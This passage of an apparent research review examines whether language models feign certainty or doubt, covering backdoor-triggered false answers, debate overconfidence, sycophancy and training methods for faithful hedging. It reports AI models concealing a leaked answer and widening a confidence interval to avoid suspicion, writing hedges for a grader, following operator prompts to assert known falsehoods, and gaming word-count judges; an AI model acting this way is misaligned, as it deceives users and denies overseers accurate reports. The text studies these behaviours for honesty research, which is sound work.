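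The study also reports scores of up to 0.99, but these pool answers from all five system prompts. A detector can score well on the pooled answers partly by identifying which ones came from a prompt that asked for falsehoods. All the scores depend on GPT-5-Nano's labels. Labels from three other models matched these on 70 to 82% of a sample of 600 answers.

As a control, the researchers tested models that others had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. Without the trigger, the six models in the main comparison answered at least 94% of questions correctly. With it, they gave 877 false answers for which the researchers had ratings. Average belief in these answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for falsehoods that models had been told to produce.

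In five of the six models, low belief still helped somewhat to identify false answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. The exception, a version of Qwen2.5-72B triggered by a woman's name, rated its false answers at 0.87 and its correct ones at 0.89, and the ratings did no better than chance at telling them apart.

The study concludes that such models behave as though they believe what they say. That would make their answers honest errors, but training may instead have taught them to maintain the falsehood when asked about it. The same models answer correctly when the name is missing, so the belief would have to come and go with an irrelevant word. Showing them their false answers in a new conversation without the name would help distinguish the two explanations. If they then rated the answers as false, their earlier high ratings would be part of the misreport.

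### Debates between models

A persuader can also convince itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions in pairs, with three speeches per side. After each speech, each model placed a bet from 0 to 100 to show its estimated chance of winning. Only one side can win, so two well-calibrated debaters who have seen the same speeches should give probabilities that add up to about 100%.

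| Set-up (60 debates each) | Average bet after the opening speech | Average bet after the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. This is clearly overconfidence, whichever side won, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. But it doesn't show that the models misreported their confidence, because each may have sincerely expected to win. If they were bluffing to unsettle their opponents, the bets their opponents could see should have been higher than their private bets, but the two were almost identical.

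The models also wrote private notes explaining their bets, and Prasad and Nguyen used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each bet with the confidence expressed in the notes. In debates between copies of the same model, Gemini rated the bet as higher in 11.6% of cases when bets were private and 10.3% when they were visible. In debates between different models, it did so in 3.1% of cases.

Prasad and Nguyen see signs of strategy in a narrower comparison, limited to notes that stated a number. These notes disagreed with the bets, in either direction, 20.4% of the time when bets were visible and 17.6% when they were private. With fewer than 200 such notes in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

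One model wrote in its notes that the debate was very close and that it would bet a bit more than 50 "in order to show how confident I am", overstating its confidence for appearance's sake. Another, debating a copy of itself, decided to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend".

That plan was a mistake. According to the rules that Prasad and Nguyen gave the evaluator, a winner kept its own bet and collected the opponent's, and a loser forfeited its bet. For a model with probability p of winning,

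expected gain = p × opponent's bet − (1 − p) × own bet

A larger bet can only increase the loss, so a model optimizing only for payoff would bet nothing. The high bets therefore can't be a rational response to the stakes, though some models may have misunderstood those stakes.

The models' confidence more likely rose because they focused on their own side. When the prompt also told them to consider why the opponent could win, their confidence rose by 3 points over the debate instead of 11. If arguing alone makes a model more confident, the certainty it later expresses may match its confidence and still mislead a listener.

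### Certainty ordered by an operator

In many of these experiments, the model sounded certain because someone had told it to, and the same can happen in a commercial product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. This was because it more often followed system prompts that steered it towards claims such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model identified the claims as false in its reasoning, but classed the requests as "low-harm" and complied.

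In Anthropic's automated audit, the same model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. A model can thus become more honest on its own initiative while also becoming more willing to follow instructions to deceive. Anthropic sensibly scores the two separately, because they need different remedies.

When an operator tells an AI to sound certain, who deceives the user depends on what the operator and the AI each know. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a jacket is "definitely waterproof".

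| What happened | Who misleads the customer |
|---|---|
| The shop gave the assistant false test results, and it believed them | The shop, while the assistant makes an honest error |
| The shop ordered the word "definitely", knowing that the jacket leaks, and the assistant is 60% sure that it doesn't | The shop, with the assistant overstating its own confidence |
| The shop asked only for a confident tone, and the assistant used it for a claim it doubted | Mainly the assistant, though the shop invited it |
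| The shop tested the jacket, found it waterproof and ordered "definitely" without mentioning the test | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, the assistant might be only 60% confident in a fresh conversation without the operator's instruction, an apparent belief gap of 40 points. But the customer may reasonably take "definitely" as the shop's assurance, which the shop is entitled to give. The instruction is also some evidence about the jacket, so reading it might sincerely make the assistant more confident. An auditor should therefore ask what the operator knew, and estimate the assistant's confidence with the instruction still in place. Neither explanation excuses Mythos 5.1's claim about the moon landing, because the model called the claim false in its reasoning even with the system prompt present.

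Mythos 5.1 weighed the likely harm before it complied, so its assessment helped determine what the user read. One could object that a model under orders is only an instrument, like a printed label, and so can't lie. On accounts that tie lying to commitment, the shop is the party that stands behind the claim, and a customer with a wet shirt would complain to the shop. But a model, unlike a label, can be trained to refuse, so some responsibility also lies with the developer. The model itself is less blameworthy than the operator, if it is blameworthy at all.

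Tests for honest error can use an order in place of an incentive, because an order can also change a model's statement without changing its belief. Given the MASK result and the remarks in its reasoning, Mythos 5.1's behavior is close to a knowing misreport. Whether it is one depends on whether the user has reason to think the model is playing a part. Someone who opened a chatbot advertised as a conspiracy theorist would, but a user of a general assistant with a hidden system prompt would not.

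## Doubt feigned to avoid blame, commitment or disagreement

A confident claim embarrasses the speaker if it turns out false, but an overly hedged one carries little risk, because the speaker looks modest if it is true and prudent if it is false. Feigned doubt is therefore hard to notice, and researchers have studied it much less than false certainty. The best evidence that a language model has feigned doubt comes from a single episode.

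### A confidence interval widened to look innocent

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that had to estimate a quantity but was forbidden to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While debugging an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model told nobody and submitted the value as its own estimate. It also had to give a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. It deliberately made this range wider than its knowledge justified so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

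A model can express confidence with an interval as well as a percentage, and a wider interval conveys more doubt. Suppose the leaked answer was 0.917 and the model gave a 95% interval from 0.887 to 0.947 (an interval made up for this example). If the interval represents a bell curve centered on the estimate, the curve's standard deviation is 0.03 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.015. A reader would then infer only a 26% probability that the true value lies within 0.005 of 0.917. A model that has just read the answer should put that probability near 100%, so the belief gap is about −74 points.

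Scoring the interval against the truth would reveal nothing wrong. The true value lies inside it, so it passes the simplest check. A common score for 95% intervals, where lower is better, is

score = width + 40 × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

The invented interval scores 0.06. An honest analyst who estimated 0.917 from the permitted data, with that much uncertainty, would get the same score. If the task had used this formula, a very narrow interval would have scored better, so by giving a wider one the model would have been giving up part of its score to avoid suspicion.

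More intervals of this kind would not help much, because although honest 95% intervals should miss the truth one time in 20, 20 in a row will all contain it 36% of the time. The estimate is a slightly better clue, since an honest analyst with this much uncertainty would match the true value to three decimal places only about 3% of the time. But elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which the model tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. If the model also adjusted its estimate, that clue would disappear too.

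The case for deception therefore depends on the model's reasoning and activations. Anthropic's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation associated with particular concepts. They also used an activation verbalizer, which translates activations into short phrases. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the broad query, which suggests the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model set its interval, and one of the verbalizer's phrases was "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

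Such phrases need caution because Anthropic (2026) warns, in its later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, that tools of this kind can hallucinate. The model had already written down its reason for widening the interval, though. It had the answer in front of it, so poor access to its own confidence can't explain the wide interval. Habitual wording can't explain it either, since the model chose the width for a purpose. Nobody reran the task without the prohibition to see whether the interval would shrink, as a strict incentive test would require. Even so, this is about the strongest evidence of a knowing misreport that a single transcript can provide.

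This behaviour also appears to be very rare. Early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and no clear cases in the final version of the model. These figures cover all kinds of concealment, not just feigned doubt. Anthropic adds that cover-ups may be more common in settings where the possibility is more obvious. A widened interval would also be hard for a monitor to spot if the model had not explained it.

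### Hedges that protect the writer

Anthropic later tested its models with the same temptation. The models solved problems using the company's internal data, with access permissions loose enough to let answers leak. Nearly all the models that had seen a leaked answer admitted it when asked afterwards. Only Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported leaks without being told to. Even when told to, Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about 25% of episodes.

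When the prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention such information in its final explanation. The models could have been concealing an act that the label made more blameworthy. But some may have avoided using the leaked answer because of the label, which would have left them with less to mention. The test also measured disclosure rather than confidence, and a model can hide where it got an answer while still accurately reporting how sure it is.

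The same card has evidence of hedges written for a grader. While training a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model's activations often represented that its code would be graded, usually when its text didn't mention this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in coding environments where a model could most easily exploit the grader, this version was aware of grading 24% of the time and was considering how to take advantage 6% of the time. In lower-risk environments, the rates were 3% and 0.5%.

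To test whether this awareness affected the model's writing, the researchers compared its activations for "The Assistant is writing code" with those for similar sentences that mentioned grading, then suppressed the difference while the model worked. The model flagged fewer minor decisions as "judgment calls", drew less attention to its own good conduct, and said less often that it had followed instructions. Its solutions stayed broadly the same, but it received less reward.

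If the model had called its decisions judgment calls only because it doubted them, suppressing its awareness of a grader shouldn't have made a difference. So at least some of these hedges were probably written for the grader. But this doesn't show that the model feigned doubt, because nobody estimated its confidence with and without the suppression. A programmer can also call a variable name a judgment call without doubting the choice, meaning only that other names would work. And a model that hedges because training rewarded it may be seeking approval as much as avoiding blame.

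The habit may matter less outside training. Anthropic found that the model showed little awareness of grading in transcripts of employees' real work. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the model hedged less, but its awareness of grading fell only modestly, so something else must also encourage the hedges. The version studied differed from the released model in important ways.

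A model can also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, but that misrepresents what it can do rather than how sure it is of a claim.

### Vague answers and denied knowledge

A model can be fairly sure of a politically awkward fact and still answer that "the evidence is mixed". Anthropic's automated audits measure "evasiveness on controversial topics", which covers refusals and overly hedged answers to socially or politically sensitive questions. One AI model questions the model under test in a wide range of simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations on Mythos Preview and about 2,900 on Mythos 5. Mowshowitz lists less evasiveness among the changes in Mythos 5.

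The audits show that evasive answers are a recognised pattern, but they can't show how much of the doubt is feigned. The score combines refusals with hedges. An open refusal doesn't misstate the model's confidence, and a hedge can be sincere, especially on a question about values. To find feigned doubt, an auditor would have to pick out a factual claim within the controversy and estimate the model's confidence in that claim separately. Suppose a model tells a statistician there is a 90% probability that a sugar tax reduced soft drink sales, but tells a voter, on the same evidence, that nobody really knows. If the voter takes this to mean about 50%, the belief gap is −40 points.

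Sometimes a model reports the facts but won't commit to what follows from them. Anthropic gave its models data analysis tasks in which the existing code contained mistakes. In one case, a script counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user. Mythos 5 also noticed the problem, but called the zeros a "convention" and kept them, though it said they lowered the results and offered to make the change. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was generally more likely than Opus 4.8 to present defects as deliberate choices. A user who read the whole reply would have the relevant facts, so this is weak evidence of feigned doubt. It better fits Hyland's account of hedging, in which a writer who has no doubt may still not want to state a claim categorically.

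The most direct way to avoid commitment is to deny knowing the answer. There is very little systematic evidence that models deny knowledge they demonstrably have. The nearest measure in the Mythos Preview audit is "disclaiming tool results", in which a model receives information it looked up, then claims that it made the information up or never received it. This false claim makes the answer seem less reliable than it is. But a model that has lost track of a long conversation might sincerely say the same thing, so a score for the behaviour can't show whether the doubt is feigned.

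*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that when the small open model Qwen2.5-7B could abstain, it did so on 94% of questions it had previously answered wrongly twice and on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. It therefore withheld many answers it could give. However, abstaining is not the same as claiming ignorance, and the model may have been unsure of answers that were right.

A better test would start with questions that a model answers correctly nearly every time in a neutral conversation. The tester would then give the model a reason to deny knowing the answer, for example by having the user say that whoever answers will be responsible for the outcome. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models profess ignorance to protect confidential or dangerous information, so models probably make some of these denials because they were instructed to. Denials that a model makes on its own initiative,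 to protect itself, would be more informative.

### When a user objects

Models often change their answers when a user challenges them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, excessive deference to what a user believes or wants to hear. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models changed 15 to 34% of their answers. OpenAI's o3 abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 18% of trials. These figures count changed answers, so they can't distinguish feigned doubt from real doubt.

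An objection can be a good reason for doubt. Suppose users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model is 90% sure of an answer and a user objects, its confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

With the same users, a model that was 99% sure should still be about 94% sure. A drop of 30 points may therefore be sincere in the first case but would be far too large in the second.

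Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much sycophancy is a real but excessive response to what users say. They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right, and varied who made it. Models adopted wrong answers from sources other than the user, far more often when the source seemed authoritative, and deferred more as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

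Shapira and colleagues then tested whether models deferred in order to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. A model that privately held to its original answer and conceded only to please the user should have conceded less when only the grader would see it. The researchers found about the same amount of deference in both conditions. They checked separately that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that information.

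This is good evidence against a calculated retreat, at least on questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence against a learned one, because a model rewarded in training for yielding might yield even when no user was watching. The prompts in both conditions also stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. The models chose between options without giving a confidence level, so the experiment couldn't detect a model that kept its answer but feigned doubt about it.

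*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) recorded each model's own judgment on moral questions before any disagreement began, and reached a similar conclusion. Models moved towards views close to their own but stopped doing so beyond a certain distance, which varied by model. They also gave the same argument different weight depending on who made it. Simple flattery would not explain these limits. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually defended its confident answers more than its doubtful ones, which also suggests that belief affects when a model gives way.

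Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct, so a firmer model is not necessarily more honest. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered rightly or wrongly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the same suggestions, the figures were 27% and 98%.

### Separating retreat from a change of mind

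Tran's study comes closer to measuring feigned doubt because it tracks several signs of confidence through the same conversation. After the model answered each trivia question, the user asked again, agreed, suggested a wrong answer or supplied the right one. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when the user only asked again and the model's accuracy did not change. In those cases P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, hardly moved, so the model expressed more doubt without becoming much less confident by this measure.

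The user hadn't objected to anything, so that gap may not be feigned doubt, though it looks like it. Tran attributes the drop mostly to the number of turns in the conversation, and saw it mainly in this one model. A habit of sounding less sure as a conversation continues would explain the drop without any motive.

By contrast, when the user pressed a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 when the model gave up a right answer for the wrong one. If the rating applied to the newly adopted answer, the model was retreating by giving the user an answer that it rated as very probably false. If the rating applied to the original answer, the fall would indicate a real change of mind. Tran describes P(True) as a judgment of the model's own proposed answer, which favours the first reading, but this is still an inference about one small model.

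Challenges also did little to correct mistakes. Repeating the question through the fifth turn corrected two of the 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already given twice. An objection that offered no alternative made right answers less stable but corrected very few wrong ones. If the model had used the challenge to reconsider, one would expect it to correct more of its errors. Giving it the right answer corrected 75 to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the wording.

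These results suggest how an experiment could separate retreat from a change of mind. It would compare an objection with a neutral request to answer again, to allow for the effect of conversation length. It would also estimate the model's own confidence after each. The figures here are invented:

| After the user's second message | Stated confidence | Own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to answer again | 82% | 88% |
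| Objection, followed by a retreat | 60% | 85% |
| Objection, followed by a change of mind | 60% | 65% |

The share of the fall that belief doesn't explain is the change in stated confidence minus the change in own confidence. For the retreat, this is

(60 − 82) − (85 − 88) = −19 points

and for the change of mind it is

(60 − 82) − (65 − 88) = +1 point

The model's actual confidence after an objection is hard to estimate, because resampling within the conversation may just produce the same insincere concession many times. It would be better to ask the model to bet on its original answer where the user can't see, or to present the objection in a fresh conversation as someone else's remark. If the model is still 85% sure of its original answer, it probably conceded to avoid disagreeing with the user.

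Researchers should also look at what the model says about its answer, not only at whether the answer changes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that a model may apologise and grant that the user has a point while leaving its claim unchanged. A count of changed answers would show only that the model kept its answer, but the user may take the apology as a sign of doubt, or even as a correction, and trust an answer that the model never reconsidered. Whether this is feigned doubt depends on what the apology conveys. "Sorry for the confusion" may be mere politeness, but "you're right, I may have got that wrong" expresses lower confidence, which is insincere if the model is as sure as before.

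A reasoning trace can sometimes show whether a model's doubt is real or feigned. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives criteria for finding sycophancy in traces from questions about images. Under one criterion, the model explicitly acknowledges the correct answer, then constructs another reading of the image to suit the user. Such a trace would be strong evidence of feigned doubt. But the criterion excludes a model that reaches the right conclusion and then merely hedges, so researchers who apply it will miss the mildest form of feigned doubt.

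A few transcripts may show such retreats. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally deferred to a user's mistaken theory despite having evidence against it. In one coding task, the model kept waiting for a file to "sync" after seeing that the settings contained the wrong file name. When a writer swore at Mythos 5 over errors in a draft, the model reasoned that the criticisms were legitimate, but a tool that translates its activations described the assistant as "caving to pressure". The errors were real, however, so the model may have sincerely agreed while also representing the user as abusive.

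Anthropic compares a model's answers more systematically by asking directly whether some invented thing exists, and then asking a question that assumes it does, such as how people usually apply it. A model that rejects the premise when asked directly but goes along with it in the other question has failed to correct the user on a point it evidently knew. Opus 4.8 was the most consistent on this test, followed by Mythos 5. The test is useful because the direct question helps estimate what the model believes. But a model may also overlook a false premise while focusing on the rest of the question, so some failures will be honest errors.

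### Claude's uncertainty about consciousness

Recent Claude models usually profess uncertainty when asked whether they are conscious. Anthropic quotes Mythos Preview as saying "I genuinely don't know what I am". Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of the model. These versions also professed uncertainty, but they usually gave a qualified "yes" when interviewers pressed for a more definite answer.

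The interviews don't establish that the model really believed the "yes" and was feigning uncertainty. Someone who thinks a claim is 55% likely to be true can honestly say they are uncertain and still answer "yes" when forced to choose. An interviewer who presses for a definite answer may also influence what the model says.

Some critics nevertheless think Claude's uncertainty about whether it has experiences is performative. They rely on *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Berg and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never reported having experiences in the control conditions, but always did after a prompt that directed their attention to their own processing. The researchers also altered features they associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Suppressing these features made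 the model claim experience much more often, and amplifying them made such claims rare. Berg and colleagues suggested that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, rather than when they report them. The critics infer that Claude also believes it has experiences, and that its training has taught it to profess doubt instead.

This inference goes well beyond the experiment. Nobody suppressed such features in a Claude model, so the critics have to assume that the Llama result carries over to Claude. In addition, Berg and colleagues studied denials, whereas the dispute about recent Claude models concerns professed uncertainty. Human writers also take their own consciousness for granted, so a model that imitates their text could claim experience whenever something disrupts its training as an assistant, whether or not it believes the claim.

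*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) provides counter-evidence. It used classifiers that read models' activations to look for a hidden belief in their own sentience, and found no reliable evidence of one. It also suggests another explanation of the Llama result, that suppressing the features may have led the model to believe it was sentient rather than stopped it from lying about a belief it already had. This evidence is also limited, because the models were relatively small and a classifier that works on ordinary facts may fail on such an unusual question.

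Anthropic considers the hedging appropriate because Claude probably has no reliable way to examine its own states. That argument concerns what Claude has good reason to believe, but a belief-relative standard also requires knowing what it does believe. Using a method that estimates which training examples contributed most to an answer, Anthropic often traced the hedges to material about uncertainty over AI consciousness. The wording varied enough to suggest that the model was not just reciting a script. Still, Anthropic thinks the model is too drawn to the subject and that its hedging is sometimes "overly performative".

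Neither point shows that the doubt is feigned. Training a model to express uncertainty may also make it uncertain. Repeating a sincere doubt too often is tiresome, but it doesn't misstate how strong the doubt is. Nobody has a good independent estimate of how confident Claude is that it is conscious, so we don't know whether its doubt is feigned.

Anthropic could repeat the Llama experiment on Claude with an added control. Researchers would suppress the features linked to deception, then ask the model about its consciousness and about things it clearly lacks, such as a childhood or hands. If it also began claiming to have those, the intervention would be changing its beliefs or the role it was playing. If only its answer about consciousness changed, it would be harder to dismiss the suspicion that the model had been hiding a belief.

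## Getting models to report the confidence they have

Most methods for improving a model's stated confidence aim at calibration, so they can succeed without making the model more candid about what it believes. A smaller group aims to match stated confidence to the model's own confidence. These methods first need an estimate of that confidence, which they usually get by resampling, and they inherit the estimate's weaknesses.

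### Prompting a model to reflect

The simplest method changes only the system prompt, so it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a master prompt to have one language model write instructions for another. The instructions draw on research into metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. They tell the second model to reflect on how sure it is and to express its uncertainty in the answer.

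The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61% across 14 models and 10 sets of questions. Faithfulness here is how closely a model's wording matches its confidence, as measured by resampling its answers. Human judges preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons. Existing calibration methods mostly didn't improve faithfulness and sometimes made it worse.

Liu, Yona and colleagues estimated a model's own confidence from 20 further answers. They generated these with beam search, which looks for the most likely sequences of words instead of drawing at random, so the share of answers that agree may differ from the share that random draws would give.

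Typical gains are also well below 61%. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, found that the prompts raised the faithfulness of the small open model Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. About two thirds of that rise came from one set of questions, where the model had started at 0.07. On two other sets, its score fell by 0.10. Its accuracy dropped from 55% to 51%.

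An operator can also remove the prompt or leave it out, as a shop might if it wanted its assistant to sound certain.

### Fine-tuning on hedges that match

Eikema and colleagues tried to make faithful hedging a habit by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on example answers. They built the examples from the model's own answers:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times, drawing the answers at random.
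2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Look up the hedge for that share on a fixed scale.
4. Have a second model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the results.

Suppose six of ten answers are that the museum is open on Mondays and four are that it is closed. Each "open" answer matches five of the other nine, so its confidence is 56% and its hedge is "likely". Each "closed" answer matches only three, so its confidence is 33% and its hedge is "somewhat doubtful". The procedure never uses the museum's real hours, so it needs no answer key.

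Creating the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The faithfulness of OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the same kind of questions, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other trivia sets. These scores are little better than the roughly 0.75 for hedging every answer at 50%, but the trained model used the whole range of hedges. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Other models may lose more accuracy. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, its accuracy fell from 55% to 38%.

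Eikema and colleagues also checked that training had changed the model's hedging but not its answers. They drew 20 answers to each question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and found that each group's share hardly changed. This check matters because a model can also close a belief gap by changing its answers.

The trained model's replies can be strange. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. On the hard trivia questions used for testing, about 73% of its answers used a hedge weaker than "possible", and a third used "impossible". These hedges may match the model's confidence, but someone who asked for a name would probably prefer "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley".

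The method also can't correct a sincere mistake. If all ten answers name the same wrong director, the model learns to call that answer "certain."

### Rewarding a model for judging its own reports

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. The model first learned to put a confidence score after every sentence. It then wrote several answers to each question and was rewarded for accuracy, calibration, correct format and faithfulness. Its scores were faithful if they matched the agreement among sampled answers.

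The new element is a second judgment. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. Let F be the share of sentences whose score falls within a set distance of the resampled confidence, and P the model's prediction of F. The quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

When an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z. If four of five scores are faithful, F is 0.8. A model that predicted 0.7 gets a multiplier of 1.99, and one that predicted 0 gets 1.36, so training reinforces the first model's answer more strongly.

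The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions: the 1,000 where it rated the match between its wording and its confidence highest, and the 1,000 where it rated the match lowest. After training, another model can turn the confidence numbers into hedges suited to the reader.

The comparison below averages results over ten sets of questions. The faithfulness measure is a revised version of the one Eikema and colleagues used, so the figures differ from theirs.

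| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Reflective prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on matched hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

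The scores in the last two rows are for numbers and those in the other rows are for wording, but turning the numbers into hedges barely changed the final row's score (0.82 and 0.83). Much larger commercial models did worse even with the reflective prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

The self-judgment seems to help most on unfamiliar questions. With it, Qwen's score rose from 0.75 to 0.85 on the kind of trivia the model had trained on, and from 0.20 to 0.82 on a set of questions about hallucinations.

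This method is more demanding than the other two because it needs repeated sampling throughout training and known answers for the accuracy reward. It is also sensitive to the choice of training questions. When the researchers chose them at random, Qwen's faithfulness still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, a failure that a developer would have counted as a success if they tracked only the belief gap.

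### How a model could close the gap without candour

A reward that subtracts the belief gap can favour the wrong behaviour. Let s be the confidence a model states in an answer and b the share of its sampled answers that agree. The reward for closing the gap is

1 − |s − b|

Suppose a model is 60% confident that the museum opens on Mondays, and that it is right about such questions 60% of the time. It says "open" in 60% of samples and "closed" in the other 40%, always adding "I'm 95% sure". Its "open" answers score 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and its "closed" answers score 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, for an average of 0.57. Suppose the developer then adds one point for every correct answer. The table compares this behaviour with three alternatives.

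| Sampled answers | Stated confidence | Reward for closing the gap | Average accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% "open", 40% "closed" | 95% in either | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 60% "open", 40% "closed" | 60% in "open", 40% in "closed" | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Always "open" | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Always "open" | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The third behaviour gets the highest reward. The model no longer gives its second choice, so resampling puts its confidence at 100%, which matches its statement "I'm 100% sure". But it has learned nothing about the museum and is still wrong 40% of the time. The fourth model gives its best guess and honestly says "60%", and the reward counts this as underconfidence. Without the accuracy points, a model that always said "closed, 100%" would also get full marks.

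Training might have made the third model sincerely certain, or only taught it to stop expressing its doubt. Resampling can't distinguish these possibilities, but a probe or a bet might.

One remedy is to estimate b from a frozen copy of the model made before training. The third behaviour then earns only 0.60 for closing the gap and 1.20 in total, while the fourth earns 1.60 and becomes the best choice. Eikema and colleagues similarly derive all their hedges from the original model's answers. But a frozen copy goes out of date if training also teaches the model new facts.

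Another remedy is to subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward. The second behaviour then earns 1.28 and the third 1.20, so candour earns slightly more. The fourth, giving a best guess with an honest "60%", falls to 0.96, so the reward still discourages it.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use the same sampled answers to reward the model and to estimate its confidence, so their models could in principle exploit this loophole. But the reward also includes calibration, and on trivia questions the trained models reported their confidence faithfully when agreement among their sampled answers was low as well as when it was high, so they had not simply settled on a single answer for every question.

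### Confessions

A developer can also ask the model for a separate report on its answer. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then receives a message asking it to confess. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a fault can't lower the reward for the original answer, so training gives the model less incentive to hide the fault.

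OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If, hypothetically, the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Confessions can stay honest even when the judge is weak. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

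*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest confessions can earn more reward than false ones because lying is harder than telling the truth. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely when the model can point to evidence, such as a sentence with the wrong number of words.

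This argument is weaker for confidence, because a judge can count words but can't see that a model was only 60% sure about a museum. The reward also depends on how completely a confession lists uncertainties, so a model might learn to add doubts it never had. The published results concern broken instructions and shortcuts, and don't compare the listed uncertainties with an independent estimate of the model's confidence. A developer could make that comparison by asking the model for a percentage for each claim and checking it against how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question again.

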